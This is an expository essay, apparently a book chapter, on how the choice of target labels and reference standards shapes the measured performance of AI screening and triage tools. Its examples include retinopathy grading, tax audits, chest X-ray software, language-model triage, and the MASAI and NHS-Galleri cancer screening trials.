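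Experiments on retinopathy show that the choice of loss matters, especially for rare grades. *Parameterized Diffusion Optimization enabled Autoregressive Ordinal Regression for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025) kept one model's structure and replaced its ordinal loss with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version did better than a standard network on two datasets and worse on two others in which some grades were very rare. Dvora and colleagues report that models trained with their loss incurred lower penalties for errors and were better calibrated than other ordinal methods, although a model trained on a table of penalties has an advantage when judged by the same kind of table. These results measure how well a model grades and don't show whether B or C would get the appointment.

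### Whether tax is missing, and how much

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared two training targets for selecting American taxpayers to audit. It used about 71,900 tax returns from 2010 to 2014 that the Internal Revenue Service had chosen at random and audited line by line. Because the sample was random, the data don't have the problem of selective labels. Some models predicted whether a taxpayer had understated the tax owed by more than $200, and others predicted the amount understated. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, which would be about 1.1 million audits a year nationwide.

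| Model | What it predicted | Tax recovered | Audits that found no substantial error | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Whether tax was missing | $6.1bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Whether tax was missing | $3.1bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | How much was missing | $10.2bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | – | $29.4bn | 0% | $0.33bn |

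The random forest, a flexible model built from many decision trees, was much better than the linear model at finding people who had misreported, but it recovered half as much money. Training it to predict the amount misreported raised its revenue from about $2,700 to $9,100 per audit, though more of the people audited had done nothing wrong.

Changing the target also changed who was selected. The random forest that predicted whether tax was missing selected almost entirely people on lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. The one that predicted the amount missing moved most audits to people on high incomes, whose missing sums were largest. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting is harder to predict among high earners. A yes-or-no target therefore tends to select people with small but predictable errors, much as "any disease" favours patient A. Adding fairness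 constraints to the yes-or-no model did far less for revenue than changing the target. The constrained model recovered between $0.5 billion and $3.0 billion, depending on the constraint.

These results assume a fixed number of audits. An audit in the highest income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind, which the agency does by post. When the budget was fixed at $125 million and people were audited in order of the prediction, the model of amounts recovered only $2.2 billion, while the yes-or-no model recovered $3.7 billion. When the researchers ranked people by predicted return per dollar spent, the model of amounts was ahead again, at $21.1 billion to $19.0 billion, but nearly all of those audits were of people on low incomes, because their audits are cheap. The amount is a better target than a yes-or-no label, but a selection rule also has to include the cost of each case.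 Black and colleagues had no figures for what an audit costs the taxpayer.

### Disagreement near the cut-off

Graders disagree most about eyes near a boundary between grades. Suppose each grader judges an eye's severity with some random error and refers the eye if the judged severity is above the cut-off. If p is the chance that a grader refers the eye, two graders disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For an eye exactly at the cut-off, p is 50% and they disagree half the time. If the eye's true severity is above the cut-off by one standard deviation of the error, p is 84% and they disagree 27% of the time. At two standard deviations, they disagree 4% of the time. Training graders better can reduce the error, so that they often disagree about fewer eyes, but they will still disagree half the time about an eye exactly at the cut-off.

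On 14,186 photographs, Baget-Bernaldiz and colleagues' model gave a different grade from the specialists' agreed grade 182 times. The two grades were adjacent in 156 of these cases. Only 68 of the 182 errors changed whether the patient was referable, and 42 of those were mix-ups between mild and moderate.

The usual summary of agreement on graded outcomes is the quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)².

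Oᵢⱼ is the share of eyes that one grader puts in grade i and the other in grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Errors are weighted by the square of their size, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. Kundu gives the usual reason for this weighting, that a prediction close to the true stage is normally a less serious mistake.

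But kappa doesn't take the cut-off into account. Suppose 1,000 eyes include 700 with no disease, 100 mild, 100 moderate, 50 severe and 50 proliferative. One model grades 50 of the moderate eyes as mild and gets everything else right. Its kappa is 0.98, but it misses a quarter of the eyes that need referral. A second model grades 40 of the proliferative eyes as moderate and makes no other mistakes. It catches every eye that needs referral, but its kappa is only 0.93, so a developer who chose by kappa would pick the first model.

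Kappa is a reasonable measure of grading for two reasons. The second model would send 40 people with urgent disease to a routine appointment, which is a serious fault if the programme has an urgent route. And if the gain from referral rises smoothly with severity, a patient whose eye is just above the cut-off loses little by waiting a year. But a programme with one kind of referral should also count the errors that put an eye on the wrong side of its cut-off.

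The squared penalty also favours middle levels when the outcome is uncertain. If a case is equally likely to be level 1 or level 4, a model minimises its expected penalty by answering 2 or 3, even though neither can be correct.

### Retinopathy of prematurity

Babies born very early can develop retinopathy of prematurity, in which abnormal vessels form in the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors judge its severity from three findings: the stage of the worst lesion (1 to 5), the lesion's zone (1 to 3, with 1 closest to the optic disc), and whether there is plus disease, meaning the vessels near the disc are swollen and twisted.

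Doctors find some of these judgements hard. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable System for Screening the Severity Level of Retinopathy*, asked five ophthalmologists to assess photographs of 136 affected eyes, and more experienced colleagues set the correct answers. The five got the stage right for 37% to 57% of eyes and the zone for 61% to 73%. When a written rule combined their findings into "mild" or "severe", the result was right for 81% to 90% of eyes. Some of this improvement is real, because many errors of stage don't change the final category. But 107 of the 136 eyes were mild, so calling every eye mild would have been right 79% of the time.

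Plus disease is a yes-or-no category, but the vessels it describes vary continuously, and experts draw the line in different places. An intermediate category, pre-plus, adds a second cutoff on which experts can disagree. As an alternative, Cruz and colleagues describe software that maps the vessels, classifies them and produces a vascular severity score from 1 (no disease) to 9 (severe disease).

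A continuous score lets a programme move its threshold without new labels, but what the score means depends on how it is built. A developer could, for example, give normal vessels a value of 1, pre-plus disease 5 and plus disease 9, then average these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. An eye with a 100% predicted probability of pre-plus disease would score 5, and so would an eye with a 50% probability of normal vessels and a 50% probability of plus disease. The baby in the second case could need treatment much more urgently.

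Derks, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening*, tested the 1-to-9 score on 66 infants in Rotterdam, using 419 eye examinations with a camera that the model had not been trained on. The average score was 1.6 for eyes without the disease, 2.3 for mild disease, 3.5 for the more serious type 2 disease, and 6.1 for type 1, which normally needs treatment. The researchers set the threshold at 2.9 and judged the same referrals by two definitions of a positive case. One definition, "more than mild", covered type 1, type 2 and anything with pre-plus disease.

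| What counted as positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| Type 1 only | 100% | 72.4% |

These figures combine both eyes of each infant. Specificity is lower in the second row because a referral for type 2 disease now counts as a false alarm. The cases missed in the first row were all less serious than type 1, and infants averaged more than three screenings each, so a later examination might have caught those cases. The second row is more relevant to a programme that aims to treat babies in time.

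The 100% sensitivity is less certain than its published lower bound of 94.7% implies, because that calculation counts repeated examinations of the same infant separately. Twelve infants received treatment, one of them without type 1 disease. If the result rests on the other 11, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 72%. Automatic referrals for poor photographs also contributed to the result. In 51 of 213 screening visits, the infant was referred because at least one eye had no usable picture, and four of these visits involved type 1 disease. The infant who was treated without having type 1 disease was also referred only for this reason.

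### Leaving out the doubtful cases

Some researchers avoid the boundary by removing the cases near it. In *An objective structural and functional reference standard in glaucoma*, Mariottoni, Jammal and colleagues (2021) wanted to replace experts' opinions of photographs with measurements. An eye counted as having glaucoma if an OCT scan showed thinning of the nerve fibre layer and a test of the field of vision showed matching loss. It counted as normal if both tests were normal. The researchers labelled all other eyes "suspect" and left their photographs out of both training and testing. This removed 4,899 of the 14,729 photographs, about a third.

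The network had an AUC of 0.92 on the remaining test photographs. At 95% specificity, its sensitivity depended heavily on disease stage.

| Stage of glaucoma | Test photographs | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 302 | 0.84 | 60.4% |
| Moderate | 258 | 0.92 | 81.8% |
| Severe | 501 | 0.96 | 85.1% |
| All | 1,061 | 0.92 | 77.3% |

The overall sensitivity is an average weighted by how many photographs of each stage the clinic happened to have, and nearly half showed severe cases. If 60% of the cases in a screening programme were early, 25% moderate and 15% severe, the same network would have a sensitivity of about 69%.

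That calculation still leaves out the suspects. When the researchers ran the network on them, the middle half of the scores ranged from 0.2% to 82.4%, so some scores were clear-cut and many others were not. A real programme has to refer these people or send them home. If it screens 900 people with normal eyes and 70 suspects, a specificity of 95% means 45 unnecessary referrals among the 900. The 70 aren't counted, so if the network flagged 20 of them, the published accuracy would be the same whether those referrals were right or wrong.

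Mariottoni and colleagues argue that screening should look for established glaucoma, because most patients notice nothing until a late stage and the earliest cases are hard to tell from normal variation. They also found that the suspects with the highest scores had thinner nerve fibre layers than those with the lowest. Their argument is a good reason to set the cut-off higher and count suspects as negative. It doesn't justify leaving them out of the test, because with that cut-off every suspect the network flags is a false positive.

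### Urgency in language-model triage

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care, and its two kinds of error do different harm. Under-triage sends a patient to care that is too slow, and over-triage takes up appointments that others need. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the two errors separately for the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race and sex to get 960 answers. Three doctors judged that half of the descriptions had a single correct level of urgency.

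| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7% in either direction | 7% in either direction |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23% in either direction | 23% in either direction |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

About 66% of these answers were correct overall, but the tool did much worse at both ends of the scale. These results suggest that it tended to choose a middle level. Otherwise, one might expect more errors at the middle levels, which have a wrong answer on either side.

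The 52% error rate is based on 64 emergency answers about only two medical situations, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the tool never under-triaged. The tool also had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't add advice such as "go to hospital if this gets worse". The study shows that the tool can miss emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing, but not how often it misses emergencies in general.

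Overall accuracy can also improve without reducing the worst errors. Adding test results and vital signs to the descriptions raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from patients who could stay at home, for whom over-triage fell from 95% to 34%. Among emergencies, under-triage rose from 47% to 56%, though this difference could be due to chance.

Unlike the glaucoma study, this one kept its doubtful cases, the other half of the descriptions, for which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The tool chose the less urgent of the two 61% of the time, and only 3 of 480 answers were less urgent than both. The tool's answers were also easiest to sway in these cases. When the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the share of answers that changed level rose from 3% to 13%, an effect that was significant only in these borderline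 cases.

Weighted kappa can also hide under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems and collected 150 answers from each.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Under-triage, all cases | Over-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 8% |
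| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

A kappa above 0.80 is commonly called "almost perfect" agreement, but Grok's advice was not urgent enough in 11 of 50 high-risk cases.

Agreement was much lower on real hospital records. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 the details of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki and compared their answers with the doctors' five-level ratings. The weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. On average, the models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had. But GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted to hospital, so a model can be more cautious than doctors on one question and less cautious on another. Newer models may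 do better, and the reference standard is again doctors' opinions.

Most emergency patients are in the middle levels of urgency, where, as *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out, a small change of level can make a large difference to the wait. Studies also define under-triage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The study with the lowest under-triage rate counted only errors that could cause harm, which may explain its low rate.

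## Which result to judge the system by

A triage tool's error rate depends on whose judgement of urgency the evaluators treat as correct. Every screening system's results depend on the reference standard in this way, and the same outputs can look mediocre against one standard and very good against another. Even a good result against the strictest standard doesn't show that screening improves anyone's health, because showing that takes a trial that follows patients for years.

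### One chest X-ray reader, three reference standards

*Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial software from the Korean company Lunit on 5,887 people who came to three Korean hospitals for a health check. All had a chest X-ray and, within a month, a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail. The software scored each X-ray from 0 to 100%, and the researchers used a threshold of 15%.

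Three specialists, relying mainly on the CT scans, identified 618 people with an abnormality that needed further tests or treatment. Some of the abnormalities were so faint on the X-ray that they were hard to see without the scan as a guide, so Kim and colleagues asked three other radiologists to examine the X-rays of these 618 people. At least one of the three saw an abnormality in 405 cases, and all three did in 227.

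| What counted as positive | People | Flagged by the software | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality on CT | 618 | 431 | 69.7% | 23.7% | 0.77 |
| Also visible on the X-ray | 405 | 335 | 82.7% | 18.4% | 0.84 |
| Also clearly visible on the X-ray | 227 | 204 | 89.9% | 11.2% | 0.87 |

The published percentages imply that the software flagged the same 1,821 people in every row. Sensitivity rises down the table because the faint abnormalities, most of which the software missed, no longer count. The predictive value falls because the software flagged 96 people with faint abnormalities, and the second standard treats them as false alarms although CT scans had confirmed the abnormalities. The glaucoma system described earlier also had a different AUC against each of three standards, but its patients differed too, whereas here only the standard changed.

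The first row shows that a programme relying on X-rays and this software would miss 187 of 618 people, or nearly a third. The second row is more useful to a hospital that already takes X-rays and wants to know whether the software detects what a radiologist might see in them. The third shows that the software missed something obvious in 23 cases. A health service deciding whether to screen people by X-ray at all should use the first row rather than the AUC of 0.87, which would mislead it.

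The software's training target also differed from all three standards. Its developers had trained it to find three kinds of abnormality (nodules or masses, consolidation, and collapsed lung), but the specialists counted ten. About two-thirds of the people with a positive CT scan had one of the other seven. At the hospital where those seven were most common, the AUC was 0.71 against CT and 0.75 against clearly visible abnormalities, compared with 0.84 and 0.95 at another hospital.

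A positive CT scan doesn't mean that someone is in danger. The most common diagnosis was a benign nodule, found in 183 people, and only 24 had cancer.

### Counting the false alarms

Sensitivity and AUC don't include the cost of false alarms. Net benefit does, because it subtracts the false positives, weighted by the odds at the threshold, from the true positives. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people and flags 40 who are ill and 160 who are not. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are one-ninth, so the net benefit per person is

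0.040 − 0.160 × (1/9) = 0.022.

A second system that found 45 of the ill people but wrongly flagged 300 others would have a net benefit of only 0.012 at the same threshold. If the disease were so dangerous that doctors would refer anyone with a 2% risk, the odds would be 1/49, and the second system would be slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.039 against 0.037. The two systems are equal at a threshold of about 3.4%, where the benefit of 5 more true positives equals the harm of 140 more false alarms. A programme therefore has to choose its threshold before it can decide which system is better.

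At a 10% threshold, the X-ray software has a net benefit of 47 per 1,000 people when judged against CT, 29 against visible abnormalities and 4 against clearly visible ones. Clearly visible abnormalities give the highest AUC but the lowest net benefit, because fewer people have them while the software flags the same number of people. The comparison assumes that one correct referral is worth nine false alarms under every standard. If clearly visible abnormalities are more serious than faint ones, they justify a lower threshold, which would narrow the gap.

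Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value. If the records include severity grades, a programme can instead weight each true positive by the expected gain for its grade. But neither calculation can establish that finding the disease helps patients.

### From cancers found to deaths prevented

Trials can measure results at several points. The number of cancers found is available almost immediately. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen, either before the next one is due or within two years if it was the last one scheduled, so counting them takes a couple of years. Counting late-stage diagnoses takes longer. Deaths from cancer matter most, but *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) notes that a trial needs thousands of participants and 5 to 15 years to measure them. Developers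 may have replaced the test by then.

The number of cancers found is the least reliable of these measures, because screening can raise it without helping anyone. Webb and colleagues cite two trials of chest X-rays for lung cancer in which doctors diagnosed more cancers in the screened group, but deaths did not fall. For the same reason, they recommend against using the number of early-stage cancers as a trial's main result.

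Interval cancers are a better measure because they are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a programme can't reduce their number by finding harmless tumours.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden used interval cancers as its main result. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. Earlier reports from the trial found that this method detected 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

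*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. The main result was 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

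MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The confidence interval extends to an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval also includes no difference, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than the evidence. The same caution applies to the lower number of invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive.

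Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and sensitivity would have risen by the same amount even if some of those cancers were harmless.

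The trial also doesn't show how the software would perform without radiologists, since at least one read every examination. It did not measure deaths, and it can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the images.

The lack of mortality data is less of a problem here than it would be for a new kind of test. Earlier trials had already shown that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, and MASAI changed only how radiologists read the images. Webb and colleagues describe a similar case in bowel cancer screening, where programmes adopted a better stool test without a new mortality trial because trials had shown that the older test saved lives. If AI-supported reading finds the same kinds of cancer at least as well, it should keep the benefit of the existing programme. This argument does not establish whether finding additional cancers brings a further benefit.

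### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Altogether, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so similar numbers in each should have had tumours. Doctors probably just found some of the 65 earlier, and will diagnose a similar number in the other group in later years. The rest, if there are any, are overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have been found without screening.

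Neither a woman nor her doctor can know whether her cancer was overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the tumour before anyone can see whether it would have stayed harmless. Researchers have to estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing populations. If screening catches dangerous tumours early, diagnoses of small tumours should rise and diagnoses of large ones should later fall by about as much. A rise in small tumours without a matching fall in large ones suggests overdiagnosis.

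*An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in Health Policy* (Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024), a University of Copenhagen working paper, used this method to compare two prediction targets. One model predicted whether a screen would find an invasive tumour, and the other predicted whether the mammogram would be abnormal. Both used age, family history, childbearing and 581 variables from Danish records of past treatment and prescriptions. The models were about equally good at ranking women by the outcome each was trained to predict, with AUCs of 0.629 and 0.625.

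Most of Denmark introduced breast screening for women aged 50 to 69 between 2007 and 2010. To find out whom screening helped, the researchers compared tumour rates before and after, first for all women and then for those each model placed in the higher-risk half. They counted tumours at least 2 cm across as large.

| Women | Fall in large tumours, per 100,000 a year | Rise in small tumours, per 100,000 a year | Estimated overdiagnosis |
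|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41 | 99 | 59% |
| Higher risk of an invasive tumour | 79 | 117 | 32% |
| Lower risk of an invasive tumour | 18 | 64 | 72% |
| Higher risk of an abnormal mammogram | 54 | 137 | 61% |

The overdiagnosis rate is the share of the additional small tumours that is not matched by a fall in large ones, so for all women it is (99 − 41)/99. A programme that screened only women at higher risk of an abnormal mammogram would find more small tumours than one that screened only women at higher risk of an invasive tumour, but would prevent fewer large ones. Large tumours fell by 34% in the first group and 40% in the second.

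Daysal and colleagues attribute the difference to what the labels contain. Many abnormal mammograms turn out to be false alarms or slow-growing cancers, so a model that predicts abnormal results well will favour women who are prone to both. A developer who compared only the AUCs would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The size of the difference is uncertain, because a comparison of years before and after a change has no control group. Earlier estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from 14% to 81%. If breast cancer was becoming more common anyway, the method would overstate overdiagnosis. It would also count a tumour as overdiagnosed if screening found it at 68 and it would otherwise have surfaced at 72, because the data stop at age 69. But these problems affect both models in much the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate.

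Breast cancer deaths also fell more among the women each model rated as higher risk than among the others. The additional fall was 32 per 100,000 a year for the invasive-tumour model and 24 for the abnormal-mammogram model, so the models differ less on deaths than on overdiagnosis. Daysal and colleagues give these figures less weight because treatment improved over the same years, possibly more for women with large tumours.

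### A blood test for many cancers

The NHS-Galleri trial in England used a more ambitious endpoint than MASAI. Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, is a blood test for fragments of DNA shed by tumours. It measures chemical tags on the DNA at more than 100,000 places, and a machine-learning classifier predicts whether the pattern suggests cancer and where the cancer might be. Most of the cancers it tests for have no screening programme, so there was no earlier evidence that finding them by screening would save lives.

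About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 took part. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Prelievo e test multicancro, la verifica invita alla prudenza*, the researchers tested the blood of 71,122 people and stored the samples of the other 71,128 without analysing them. Participants gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The main endpoint was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses among 12 types of cancer that cause many deaths. A stage III cancer has grown into nearby tissue, and a stage IV has spread to distant parts of the body.

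The test increased detection. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. Doctors found 21% fewer cancers in the tested group outside screening, such as after symptoms appeared. In total, the tested group had 237 more cancers diagnosed. As in MASAI, further follow-up will show how many of these extra cancers were found early and how many would never have come to light without screening.

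But the main endpoint, the combined number of stage III and IV cancers, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Newsmax's *Study: Blood Test Fails to Catch Cancer Earlier* (2026) reports that the trial had aimed for a 20% reduction.

The dispute is about stage IV alone, where diagnoses of the 12 cancers fell by 14%. LBC's *Blood test to detect multiple cancers before symptoms appear ‘feasible at scale’* gives reductions of 9%, 22% and 26% in the first, second and third rounds of testing. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer*, Charles Swanton, who led the study, calls the fall clinically meaningful because the outlook is much worse at stage IV than at earlier stages.

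GRAIL (2026) offers two explanations for why the combined figure did not fall. The first is that the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. If a control group has 100 stage III and 100 stage IV cancers, and testing moves 14 from stage IV to stage III, the tested group has 114 and 86. The total is still 200, so the combined endpoint doesn't reflect the shift, even if it saves lives. The second explanation is that the first round of testing found stage III cancers that already existed but had caused no symptoms, while similar cancers in the control group may not have been diagnosed yet.

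The first explanation is a fair criticism of the endpoint, although GRAIL helped choose it. The second is harder to assess. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, say that a trial of this kind should follow people for at least one screening interval after the last test, so that diagnoses in the control group can catch up. NHS-Galleri met this standard by following people for a year. Some slow-growing cancers may take longer to cause symptoms, and if GRAIL is right, the tested group's results should improve relative to the control group's as those cancers appear in the control group.

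Critics place more weight on the endpoint the researchers chose in advance. Adewole Adamson, a cancer researcher at the University of Texas, told reporters that the study had failed, "end of story". According to Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'*, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research said the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify". Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* that an editorial published with the full results in September 2026 concluded that the test is not ready for population-wide screening.

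Their caution has a statistical reason. A trial with many possible results will usually produce some that look good by chance, so researchers name the main one beforehand. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry also fixes the order of the tests that make up the main endpoint. Under such a plan, a later test can't confirm a benefit once an earlier one has failed. The fall in stage IV cancers is a good reason to keep following the participants, but it doesn't replace the result the trial was designed to measure.

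An independent forecast made before the results shows how optimistic the original aim was. In *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues used English cancer records to simulate a trial of this kind, and predicted 6% to 23% fewer late-stage cancers after three years and 6% to 9% fewer cancer deaths after five. Bowel cancer contributed most to the predicted fall in late-stage disease, while lung cancer contributed most to the fall in deaths. So even in a successful trial, much of the main result, the fall in late-stage cancers, might have come from cancers other than those in which the test saved the most lives.

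### When late-stage cancer can stand in for deaths

The NHS-Galleri trial used late-stage cancer as a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Webb and colleagues report that the NHS planned to begin a population screening programme in early 2026 if the trial went well, years before researchers could count deaths. Starting then would have been reasonable only if fewer late-stage cancers reliably mean fewer deaths.

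One way to check is to look at past trials that measured both. In a JAMA paper, researchers led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer compared the percentage reduction in stage III and IV cancers with the percentage reduction in deaths from the cancer being screened for in each of 41 randomised trials.

| Cancer | Trials | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
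| Ovarian | 4 | 0.99 (0.51 to 1.00) | 1.15 |
| Lung | 12 | 0.92 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.75 |
| Breast | 6 | 0.70 (−0.26 to 0.96) | 0.28 |
| Bowel | 11 | 0.39 (−0.27 to 0.80) | 0.40 |
| Prostate | 4 | −0.69 (−0.99 to 0.81) | −3.58 |

A slope of 0.28 means that when one breast screening trial reduced late-stage cancer by 10 percentage points more than another, it tended to reduce deaths by only 2.8 points more. The agency's summary, IARC (2024), describes the relationship between the two reductions as close for lung and ovarian cancer and weak for bowel and prostate cancer. Hilary Robbins, one of the researchers, warned in an IARC (2024) press release that even a successful result in the English trial would not guarantee that the test saves lives.

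Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) pooled 57 trials in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* and were more hopeful. They found correlations of 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. Both analyses support the surrogate for lung cancer but differ on how far it can be trusted for other cancers.

Two papers from 2026 argue that these correlations can't show whether late-stage cancer is a reliable surrogate for deaths. If a screened group has fewer late-stage cancers by chance, it will probably also have fewer deaths, whether or not screening did anything. Trials will then show a correlation that comes only from chance. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening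 affected neither late-stage cancer nor deaths. The usual analysis still found a significant link between the two in 94% of the sets. They conclude that the completed ovarian trials provide little evidence about the surrogate, despite the correlation of 0.99.

Sasieni and colleagues also found the opposite problem. In their simulations, the correlation averaged only 0.61 when late-stage cancer was a perfect surrogate, because the trials were too small to measure deaths precisely. It still averaged 0.41 when screening reduced late-stage cancer but prevented no deaths. As first author of the main NHS-Galleri paper, Sasieni has an interest in whether late-stage cancer is an acceptable endpoint, but Long and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion about the correlations.

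A single trial may reveal little about whether cancer stage is a good surrogate for deaths. Webb and colleagues report that in the largest ovarian trial, in the UK, screening reduced stage IV cancers by 25% but deaths by only 4%, with a range from 17% fewer deaths to 10% more. That range is too wide to prove that stage is a poor surrogate, though some researchers have taken the result as proof. It is also too wide to assume that a fall in stage IV cancers means lives saved.

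Sasieni and colleagues propose asking how screening is supposed to prevent deaths and then testing each step. Suppose that patients whose cancers screening catches early do as well as other patients at the same stage. If L and E are the numbers of late and early cancers in the control group, F_L and F_E are the shares that prove fatal, and screening reduces late-stage cancers by a proportion r, their model implies that deaths fall by

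r × L(F_L − F_E) / (L × F_L + E × F_E).

In their figures for lung cancer, 90% of late cases and 10% of early ones are fatal, and there are two late cases for every early one. A 20% fall in late-stage cancer therefore means 17% fewer deaths. The same fall means 10% fewer deaths with their figures for breast cancer, and about 1% fewer for liver cancer, where 85% of even the early cases are fatal. So the first things to check are whether survival is much better at an early stage and whether late-stage cancers cause a large share of the deaths. Doctors can check both from existing records before a trial begins.

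Researchers can also check whether the cancers a test detects are as treatable as others at the same stage. This is a particular concern for blood tests. Webb and colleagues cite evidence that early cancers which shed enough DNA to be detected may have a worse outlook than other early cancers, so finding them sooner might not change the outcome. To check this, researchers can test blood taken at diagnosis from patients who were never screened, then compare survival between those whose cancers the test detects and those whose cancers it misses. If survival differs, Sasieni and colleagues recommend using these survival data to predict deaths in the trial instead of just counting late-stage cancers. They would also analyse the control group's blood, which NHS-Galleri has stored.

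The last checks concern what happens after a positive result, since early detection is of little use to someone who then waits months for treatment. In their view, even a surrogate that passes all of these checks justifies only starting a pilot programme while the trial continues to measure deaths. NHS-Galleri is due to follow its participants until six years after the last one joined, so its mortality results are expected in about 2028 or later.

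## How to choose and test a target

A trial that counts deaths takes years, so developers have to choose a target long before anyone knows whether it leads to better health. Ideally, they would decide what information the programme needs and then collect it. Most instead search existing records for something close enough.

### Making do with the data at hand

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, 8 in education and 7 in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. The researchers also gave them a hypothetical task to see how they reasoned about an unfamiliar problem. The data scientists often began with a vague idea, such as a patient's "healthcare need" or the "authenticity" of a student's writing, and had to find something in the data to represent it.

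The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed weighed five things when choosing a target: whether it captured the concept they wanted to measure (validity), how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would carry over to other settings, and what resources it required. If a candidate did badly on one of these, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one, and some gave up on the project. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, French for making do with what is available, and want new tools to support the practice rather than replace it with a rigid procedure.

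But choosing a target because it is easy to predict can lead to a poor one. The first Epic sepsis model looked accurate partly because doctors had already started treating many of the patients it flagged. A team that kept changing targets until the AUC rose could easily choose a label with the same problem. Fifteen interviews are not enough to establish how often this happens.

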